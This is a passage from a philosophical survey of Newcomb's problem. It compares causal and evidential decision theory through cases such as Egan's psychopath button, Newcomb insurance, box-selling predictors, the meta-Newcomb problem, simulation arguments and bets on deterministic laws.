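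Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, his own death at −100 and leaving things as they are at 0. He starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but would put it at 90% if he pressed the button and 4% if he didn't. Using his initial beliefs, CDT values pressing at

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5,

which is better than refraining. EDT values it at

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89,

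so it advises him to leave the button alone.

EDT also recommends pressing if Paul is sure enough that he isn't a psychopath. These figures imply that psychopaths are 171 times as likely to press as other people. If that ratio stays the same, EDT recommends pressing only when he is more than about 99.94% sure, while CDT's initial calculation favours pressing once he is more than about 91% sure. If he is certain, both theories recommend pressing, because pressing gives him no evidence about his type.

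Lewis compared EDT to an ostrich that declines a good thing to avoid bad news. *Egan and Agents* turns the comparison against CDT, since Paul would be ignoring news about whether pressing will kill him. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is bad news about money that the agent's act cannot add or remove, whereas pressing the button is bad news about what pressing will cause, which a causal decision theorist is supposed to care about.

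Defenders of CDT therefore deny that Paul should act on his first calculation. Schwarz thinks Paul should become undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he becomes less confident that he would survive it. With the figures above, pressing and not pressing are equally good when he thinks he is about 9% likely to be a psychopath, which happens when he is about 6% likely to press.

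Joyce works through another of Egan's examples, Murder Lesion. The agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A successful shot is worth 10, a miss is worth −10 because the tyrant will have the agent tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, and of those without it, 10% do. The value of shooting is 4 on CDT's first calculation. But anyone who shoots is 75% likely to have the lesion, so the value under EDT is −5.

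A deliberating CDT agent ends up thinking they are as likely as not to have the lesion, but they can get there in two ways. If they assume that the lesion influences them as much as it does anyone else, they finish 40% inclined to shoot. If they think they can become more inclined to shoot whether or not they have the lesion, they finish 60% inclined. Joyce prefers the first approach, which he associates with compatibilism, but admits he has no principled argument against the second. The equilibrium therefore depends partly on how free agents think they are to act against their type.

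On either approach, Joyce allows the agent to shoot or not shoot once they reach equilibrium. He thinks decision theory shouldn't go further than this. By the same reasoning, Paul may press the button when he finishes deliberating, even though anyone who presses it is still 90% likely to be killing himself. The equilibrium theory therefore doesn't require Paul to press, but most people want it to forbid pressing.

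In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. The button is still a new problem for people who take both boxes because they care about what their acts cause, though Ahmed may be right about someone who defends two-boxing no matter what.

### Insuring against the prediction

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem adds a bet on whether the predictor was right. The agent first takes one box or two. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is always empty. Before opening anything, the agent must make one of two bets. Betting that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoffs from Neal, with a last column added for the average payoffs when the predictor is right 80% of the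 time.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Average at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one, bet "right"** | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| **Take one, bet "wrong"** | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| **Take two, bet "right"** | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| **Take two, bet "wrong"** | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

By the second stage, the agent has taken one box or two, and followers of both theories treat that act as evidence about the prediction. At 80% accuracy, a bet on "right" gains $5 on average and a bet on "wrong" loses $5, so they bet on "right". A CDT agent who foresees this takes one box if they initially thought the predictor probably expected one-boxing, and two if they thought it probably expected two-boxing.

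Someone who takes one box and bets on "right" would have had $50 more, whatever the prediction was, by taking two and betting on "wrong". Someone who takes two and bets on "right" would have had $50 more by taking one and betting on "wrong". Ahmed concludes that two-boxers can't use "you could have done better" as an argument against one-boxers, because it applies to two-boxers too. He grants that it also applies to EDT, which recommends the plan in the first row.

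Neal answers that nobody could set up this problem without fantastic technology. A CDT agent who compares whole plans will reject the two dominated ones, which leaves the plans that bet on "wrong". If the agent leans towards taking two boxes, they come to think the predictor expected this, which makes taking one look better. Leaning towards one box has the opposite effect. Neal imagines an agent who can press a button to switch between one box and two until a hidden timer runs out. The agent will keep switching, so the final choice will in effect be random, with each act equally likely. A predictor who can't foresee the outcome will be right about such agents only half the time, but the bets require it to be right more than 75% of the time.

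Neal thinks the predictor could do better only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. The agent would then have to consider that it might be the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction. Under that assumption, CDT, like EDT, favours taking one box and betting on "right", which pays close to $125 if the simulation is accurate. The agent has no reason to change the plan at the second stage, so the conflict between planning and acting disappears.

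The answer works for agents whose hesitation makes them unpredictable. But Ahmed's CDT agent, who expects to bet on "right", doesn't hesitate in this way. Leaning towards the act that matches the prediction they first thought likely makes them more confident of that prediction. A predictor might therefore be able to forecast such agents from their first impressions, without simulating them. Neal doubts that first impressions should settle the matter but doesn't pursue the point.

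### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which CDT agents lose money that they could keep by walking away. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer can't make an unpredictable random choice. A buyer therefore finds the money 25% of the time and gains, on average,

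0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT recommends buying nothing. FDT does too, according to Oesterheld and Conitzer.

A CDT buyer reasons that a box is empty only if the seller expected them to buy that box. The seller can't have expected them to buy both, so the buyer thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to them, which is more than its price. Once they have paid, the buyer agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

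Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after she has made her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But a CDT buyer who expects to purchase a box on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents on it, so they pay the 20 cents. As in Joyce's two decisions about the vials, CDT treats a later choice as something to predict rather than decide now. In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice changes after the examination because the agent has lost control over the box. Here the prediction came before both decisions, so the buyer loses no control between Monday and Tuesday.

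The most obvious reply is that a CDT buyer would be unpredictable, and Neal suggests that the argument about insurance might extend to this case. But the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right about the purchased box 55% of the time, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 will make a CDT buyer pay for a box that loses money on average. People also show exploitable patterns when they try to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

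A buyer could escape the original scheme by tossing a truly unpredictable coin. But if the seller can see the buyer toss a coin, she can respond by emptying both boxes. Buying at random then loses money, so a CDT buyer won't toss the coin and is predictable again.

Other replies revise CDT. One revision has the buyer choose a policy on Monday and keep to it. This buyer would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but the revision doesn't help when there is only Tuesday's sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it more promising to let the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Each box might be the one that is probably empty, so the buyer declines both. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every set of probabilities.

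In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the argument relies on the beliefs a buyer has before deliberating. He thinks a CDT buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, a buyer torn between the boxes has an even chance of finding the $3 and makes 50 cents on average, while an EDT agent makes nothing. If the seller can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, or that perhaps there is no rational advice to give.

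The first half of this reply is strong, but the second relies on intuition where a defense of CDT requires an argument. A buyer who is certain of buying nothing should think that both boxes are probably full, and buying one then looks profitable under CDT.

Schwarz is more puzzled by a related case from Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes, arranged in a cycle, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a $100 debt in the one before. If the predictor foresaw the first choice, the next box is worth $100 more than the one the agent holds, whether or not the predictor expected a swap. CDT therefore recommends swapping, and the agent probably ends up $60 poorer. An EDT agent keeps the first box and breaks even.

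Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem because the predictor has treated the two agents differently in advance. It put nothing in the box it expected the EDT agent to take first, and a $100 debt in the box it expected the CDT agent to take first. If the CDT agent kept that box, they would lose $100 instead of $60.

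## Whether the predictor's past decision fixes the outcome

In the standard problem, the predictor's decision fixes what is in the opaque box before the agent chooses, because under the rules nobody can change the contents after the examination. "Outcome" could also mean what the agent does or how much money the agent leaves with, but the rules don't imply that the predictor's decision fixes either.

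The predictor's decision doesn't fix the act, any more than a correct weather forecast makes it rain. The agent's type influences the act, but the predictor only detects the type. Even if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything people do, the decision to fill a box is a tiny part of those events.

The payout depends on both what is in the opaque box and what the agent chooses. If the box is full, the agent can still leave with $1,000,000 by taking only that box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If it is empty, the same choices yield $0 or $1,000.

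If the predictor is infallible, its past decision seems to fix the outcome, since nobody would ever leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. An onlooker who saw that the opaque box was full could then infer that the agent would take only that box. But this inference relies on the predictor's perfect record as well as on the box's contents, and the onlooker could equally infer the contents from the agent's choice, so it doesn't show that either causes the other.

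### "If I took one box, the million would be there"

Suppose an agent is about to take both boxes, and the opaque box is empty. The sentence "If I took only the opaque box, I would get the million" has two readings. On the ordinary reading, we keep the past as it was until just before the choice, change the act and work out what follows. The box would still be empty, so the sentence is false. On the backtracking reading, we ask how the past would have led to the different act. The agent would have been a one-boxing type, the predictor would have noticed, and the million would be in the box, so the sentence is true.

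| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Backtracking reading, with an accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **"If I took one box, the million would be there"** | True if the box is full, false if it is empty | True |
| **"If I took both boxes, the million would be there"** | True if the box is full, false if it is empty | False |

Whether the million is in the box depends on the agent's act under the backtracking reading, but not under the ordinary one. Under the ordinary reading, "If the agent took one box, the million would be there" and "If the agent took both boxes, the million would be there" are either both true or both false.

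Lewis made the ordinary reading precise. Ahmed explains it in a draft paper, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, with the example of Richard Nixon not pressing the button on his washing machine. To work out whether his clothes would have been ready an hour later if he had pressed it, we consider the possible worlds most like ours in which he does. These worlds match ours until just before he presses it. Then a "small miracle" happens, perhaps one extra neuron firing in his brain, and everything afterwards follows the usual laws. In Newcomb's problem, the miracle happens after the predictor has prepared the box, so the contents are the same in those worlds as in ours.

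Lewis contrasts this ordinary counterfactual with "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", the kind of sentence that persuades one-boxers and that two-boxers can also accept.

A barometer shows why someone might want to ignore backtracking when making a choice. On a backtracking reading, it is true that if the needle had pointed to "storm" this morning, the air pressure would have been low. But nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle.

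Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended the backtracking reading. As Price and Liu report the argument, two-boxers say the ordinary reading should guide choice because people who ignore it would have done better by choosing otherwise. That claim is itself an ordinary counterfactual, so Horgan thought two-boxers could not defend their standard over the one-boxers' without assuming it.

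Everyday English allows both readings. Gallow (2021), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people on a high roof with no safety net. One says that if the other jumped, they would die. The other replies that they have no death wish, so if they jumped, there would be a net. Neither statement seems false.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against two-boxers from the flexibility of English. If the predictor never makes a mistake, an undecided agent seems entitled to say both "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it". On the ordinary reading, the statement about the act the agent won't perform must be false. The paper questions whether English works this way.

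That may be right about English, but it doesn't show which reading should guide a choice. The person on the roof is right about the net but would still be foolish to jump. A one-boxer can answer that this person can see there is no net, just as an agent with transparent boxes can see whether the million is there. If the view were blocked, and people who jumped had nearly always landed in a net, the original disagreement would return.

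It isn't clear that the rational choice depends on backtracking. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) describes the usual view that one-boxing is rational if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer can accept this dependence and still use the dominance argument, and Carlson replied that Fischer's argument fails. EDT's recommendation doesn't depend on whether this counterfactual dependence holds, because its formula uses only the probability of the million given each act.

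### Whether an effective strategy is a cause

Price and Liu question the assumption, shared by both readings, that everyone knows which way causation runs in this case. They favour the view that an act is a cause of a result because it is a rational way to get that result, rather than being a rational way to get it because it is a cause.

This is a version of the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price set out in 1993. Its main idea, as Price describes it, is that the notions of cause and effect are essentially connected to people's ability to intervene in the world. In Gallow's summary, one thing causes another if it would be rational for someone who wants only the second to choose the first. Price and Liu say that someone who wants only the million should take one box, so on this theory taking one box causes the million to be there. CDT then recommends one-boxing,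 and its disagreement with EDT disappears.

The theory doesn't treat every correlation as causal. Price and Liu apply it to the smoking lesion, with a gene in place of the lesion. People who give up smoking in order to avoid cancer have the gene just as often as smokers do, so they get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking. Giving up is therefore an ineffective strategy for avoiding cancer, whereas people who take one box in order to get the million usually get it.

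Michael Dummett, whose envelope example Price and Liu use, wrote in 1954 that saying "Click!" only "quasi-caused" the absence of a bill. By 1964 he was writing of backwards causation. Price and Liu regard this change as a choice of words. In their view, one can say either that CDT has exceptions or that causation sometimes runs backwards, and one should take one box in both cases.

Price and Liu compare Newcomb's problem with a case in which a reliable crystal ball shows that a fair coin is about to land tails. Lewis would say that the chance of tails is still 50% but that the agent should ignore it. The philosopher Ned Hall would say that the chance is no longer 50%. Both would refuse an even bet on heads. Only a stubborn person would insist that the coin is fair and take the bet. Price and Liu think that two-boxers are equally stubborn about causation.

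The comparison is unfair to two-boxers in one respect, because the person who bets on heads has the wrong expectation about the coin, whereas two-boxers and one-boxers agree about how often one-boxers will find the million. Price had already argued for a modest subjectivism about causes in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT that, he argues, can handle knowledge of the future without any such change to the account of causes.

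Ahmed is an evidentialist but doesn't accept the agency theory as an account of the ordinary notion of a cause. He thinks the notion developed to serve several purposes. People use it to mark what they can manipulate, but also to trace continuous processes, make predictions and give explanations, and a theory based on one of these uses will probably miss the others. He adds that if determinism is true, the agency theory may imply that every human act causes all the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all.

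Joyce's definition of Newcomb's problem also rules out backwards causation, so by that definition Price and Liu are discussing a different problem. They reply that nobody may stipulate normal causation in a case that puts the normal notion in doubt. But it seems possible to state the disagreement without the word "causation". Two-boxers can say that if an experimenter assigned the acts at random, one-boxers would find the million no more often than two-boxers. Price and Liu can say that among people who make up their own minds, one-boxers find it far more often. Both statements are true, so Price and Liu need a reason to test a strategy's effectiveness among people who choose for themselves rather than among people whose acts are assigned at random.

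### Whether the prediction has to come first

Two-boxing can seem to follow from the fact that the million is already either in the box or not. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) shows that the argument holds even if the contents are not yet settled, as long as the agent's act has no effect on whether the agent gets the million.

Newcomb's problem doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. A computer could run a process that would justify one and trigger a machine that pays out the million. Whether anyone looks at the result and forms a belief about the choice makes no difference to the agent.

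The most obvious process of this kind is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-by-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or, less exactly, another person. Suppose two people in separate rooms can each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other declines the $1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same four payouts as Newcomb's problem.

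If the other person instead chooses next week, no past event has determined where the million goes when the first agent decides. CDT still recommends taking the $1,000, because the other person's decision won't depend on it. EDT still recommends declining it if the two people are similar enough. The predictor's decision therefore matters in CDT because the agent can't influence it, not because it is in the past.

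*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes an agent who doesn't know whether the predictor acts before or after the agent chooses. About half the time, the predictor decides in advance whether to fill the box, as usual. Otherwise it observes the choice first and puts in the million only if the agent takes one box. A second forecaster, the Metapredictor, has an excellent record of predicting both the agent and the predictor. It announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the predictor will act afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the predictor has already acted.

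| | Predictor has already acted | Predictor will act after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Agent takes two boxes** | $1,001,000 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box and expects a million. A CDT agent seems to keep switching between the two choices. If it expects to take both boxes, it should think that the predictor is still waiting, so taking one box would cause the predictor to put in the million. If it expects to take one box, it should think that the contents are settled, so taking both is better.

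The circle is less troublesome than it looks. Suppose the agent can't affect when the predictor acts and trusts the Metapredictor completely. Let q be the agent's confidence in taking both boxes, which is then also the probability that the predictor is still waiting. If it is waiting, one-boxing is $999,000 better, and if it has already acted, two-boxing is $1,000 better. So CDT values one-boxing more highly by

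q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

This is zero when q is 0.001. The agent leans towards taking one box when q is higher, and towards taking both when it is lower. An agent who deliberates as Skyrms describes therefore ends up 99.9% sure of taking one box.

Complete trust in the Metapredictor is also a demanding assumption. If its announcement is wrong 1% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, even an agent who is certain to take one box should think there is a 1% chance that the predictor is still waiting. One-boxing then has an expected payoff $9,000 higher than two-boxing, and the difference is larger if the agent is less certain of taking one box. CDT therefore recommends one box however certain the agent is, for the same reason as when the agent suspected a trapdoor.

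### Two probability models

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also conclude that the order of events is irrelevant, but they attribute the whole paradox to a badly specified problem. Gregory Benford, a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would take only one box, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

Wolpert and Benford describe two players, whom they call Fearful and Realist. Fearful takes one box and Realist takes both. The probability of a particular choice together with a particular forecast can be written in two ways:

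P(choice & forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice & forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

Fearful uses the first line. The predictor sets P(forecast | choice), which is its accuracy, and the agent sets P(choice). The agent then does best by always one-boxing. Realist uses the second line. The predictor sets P(forecast), and the agent sets P(choice | forecast), which must be the same for both forecasts because the agent doesn't know which was made. The agent then does best by always two-boxing.

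Wolpert and Benford prove that the two players can't both be right about who sets what. Suppose the predictor has the same accuracy, α, for both acts, and the agent's choice is independent of the forecast. A forecast of one-boxing must then be equally likely whichever act the agent chooses. Its probability is α if the agent takes one box and 1 − α if the agent takes both, so

α = 1 − α, which means α = 0.5.

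If an agent's choice doesn't depend on the forecast, the predictor can always be right only if the agent is certain to choose one particular act. For example, the predictor can't always be right about an agent who takes both boxes three quarters of the time whatever the forecast. Wolpert and Benford conclude that a person has to decide which game is being played, after which maximising expected payoff and choosing the dominant act no longer conflict. They call perfect prediction a red herring because almost any accuracy gives the same result.

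The proof is correct, but Realist isn't a causal decision theorist. Neal objects that if the forecast were independent of the choice, the predictor would have no skill, and the predictor's skill defines the problem. Two-boxers can accept that the forecast correlates with the choice, since they deny only that the choice influences the forecast.

Both of Wolpert and Benford's models also leave out the agent's type. With the type included, a single model is enough:

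P(type) × P(forecast | type) × P(choice | type).

The model fits the earlier example with evenly divided types, in which the forecast is right for 93.2% of one-boxers and 93.2% of two-boxers, even though no act affects any forecast. It contains everything both sides agree on, but they still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

Wolpert and Benford say their solution doesn't need controversial ideas such as causation, but which probabilities a player can "set" is a question about control. They acknowledge in a note that Fearful's game corresponds to a predictor who acts after seeing the choice. The rules don't allow this, so on a causal reading their analysis favours Realist.

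### An agent who may be the simulation

Lewis's replica leads to Neal's argument that causal decision theory supports one-boxing because participants can't tell whether they are the original or the predictor's conscious simulation. The argument relies on functionalism, the view that minds depend on how a system works, not what it is made of.

Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance of being the simulation and cares only about how much the real participant wins. An agent who is the simulation determines what goes into the box. Taking one box puts the million there, and taking both leaves the box empty, so one-boxing is $1,000,000 better. The real participant may or may not go on to take the extra $1,000, but the simulation's choice doesn't affect that. For an agent who is the real participant, the contents are settled and two-boxing is $1,000 better. CDT therefore puts one-boxing ahead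 by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The argument requires much less than an even chance of being the simulation. If s is the probability of being the simulation, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, or when s is greater than 1 in 1,001.

The predictor's decision still fixes what is in the real participant's box, but the agent no longer knows whether that decision lies in the past. The case is therefore much like Bostrom's, except that the agent is unsure who they are rather than when the predictor acts.

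The argument for one-boxing depends on whose winnings the agent cares about. A selfish simulation that expects to vanish when the test ends gains nothing from filling somebody else's box. An agent who wants money only for themselves, and thinks there is an even chance of being real, should expect $500 more from two-boxing. Neal stipulates that participants have no wish to affect what other participants receive. The argument therefore works only if the simulation regards the real participant as itself, or at least cares about that person in the same way.

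Neal also considers unreliable simulations, which a predictor might run several times to get a better forecast. Participants may then do best by randomizing their choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, and the participant and the simulations all use the same rule. A small chance of taking both boxes sometimes earns the real participant an extra $1,000, while two or more of the simulations will very rarely take both boxes. The best probability of taking both boxes is about one in 6,000, which is worth roughly eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

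### Bets on deterministic laws

CDT holds the contents of the box fixed when comparing acts. In a draft paper, Ahmed asks what happens if an agent holds the whole past fixed in this way and also believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens.

Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She takes the first bet by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

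| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Suzie raises her hand** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Suzie lowers her hand** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect what the world was like 10 million years ago, and raising her hand pays $9 more than lowering it whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends raising it. But Suzie is sure of determinism, so she knows that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she lowers it.

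The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, so a committed two-boxer might accept the loss. Ahmed replies that everyone he has asked prefers the second bet, including causal decision theorists, who insist that their theory doesn't recommend the first. He adds that few people seriously believe in infallible predictors, while many sensible people believe in determinism. The problem doesn't depend on strict determinism either. If the laws make Suzie's act only 80% predictable from the distant past, and the payoffs are $3 and $1 instead of $10 and $1, CDT recommends a bet that loses an average of 20 cents rather than one that gains an average of 20 cents.

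The small miracle in Lewis's account creates a problem. If determinism is true and the past stays as it was, Suzie can act differently only if a law fails. As Schwarz describes the difficulty in a blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*, people can't influence the distant past or the laws, so it seems that they should hold both fixed when they compare their options. But the distant past and the laws together entail what people will do, which leaves only one option.

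*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) turns this into a proof using two cases. In both, the agent thinks a set of deterministic laws, D, is probably true. In the first, the agent raises a hand to say D is true or keeps it down to say D is false, and cares only about being right. Raising it seems obviously correct. The second case is a Newcomb problem. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises the hand. The agent gets a large prize if H is true and a small one for keeping the hand down. Keeping it down corresponds to two-boxing, so CDT should recommend it.

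No theory that values each act by supposing that the agent performs it can give both of these answers. Let h₁ be the probability of H on the supposition that the hand goes up, and h₂ the probability of H on the supposition that it stays down. The proof then comes down to three steps:

1. In the Newcomb case, keeping the hand down has to be better however large the large prize is. This requires h₁ to be no greater than h₂.
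2. If D is true, H is true exactly when the hand goes up. So if the hand goes up, the probability that D is true is at most h₁. If it stays down, the probability that D is false is at least h₂.
3. Saying that D is true is therefore right with a probability of at most h₁, and saying that it is false is right with a probability of at least h₂. Since h₁ is no greater than h₂, saying that D is true can't be the better bet.

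For example, an agent might be 95% sure of D and think H is as likely as not. If the agent keeps the probability of H at 50% while considering either act, D can be at most 50% likely on either supposition. Holding the past fixed therefore greatly lowers the agent's confidence in the laws.

Elga lists several ways out and finds a drawback in each. Evidentialists can give up two-boxing. Joyce holds that if D is true, one of the two acts is impossible, so the agent isn't facing the kind of decision that the dominance argument covers. Ahmed would answer that decision theory should advise people whether or not their acts turn out to be determined. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to Lewis's account of counterfactuals. A theory might also hold the laws fixed in one case and the past in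 the other, but Elga thinks it would be hard to say in general when to do which.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the agent may end the two cases with different beliefs, because the prizes can change what the agent expects to do. In one of Fusco's examples, a reliable predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if it expects the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expects the agent to travel. An agent who starts out 75% sure of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. On Skyrms's account, the agent becomes certain of staying. If the predictor instead pays $20 into the agent's bank account for an expected stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case, the same agent becomes certain of travelling. Fusco thinks an agent can likewise end up with different beliefs in the bet on the laws than in the Newcomb case.

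This explains well how one agent can end up with different beliefs in two games, but the proof still seems to apply. Fusco also holds that two-boxing is better in the Newcomb case whatever the agent currently expects to do. If so, h₁ is no greater than h₂ for the beliefs the agent ends up with in the bet on the laws, and the other two steps follow as before. To avoid the proof, Fusco would have to stop holding H fixed in that bet, but Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, arguing that practical advice doesn't depend on the answer.

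A more promising response for causal decision theorists is to hold less of the past fixed. Elga mentions theories on which, if the agent had acted differently, the past would have been different but the laws would have been the same. Under such a theory, Suzie should lower her hand, and the agent in Elga's Newcomb case should raise theirs. This means giving up two-boxing in that case, but few people care about the exact state of the world in 1900. The theory might still recommend two-boxing in the standard problem, because the past could differ in microscopic details without changing what the predictor put in the box.

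An agent can also act against an ordinary predictor's forecast, since that only requires the forecast to be wrong. Some two-boxers leave with $1,001,000, but nobody who raises a hand for Billy will ever collect the $10.
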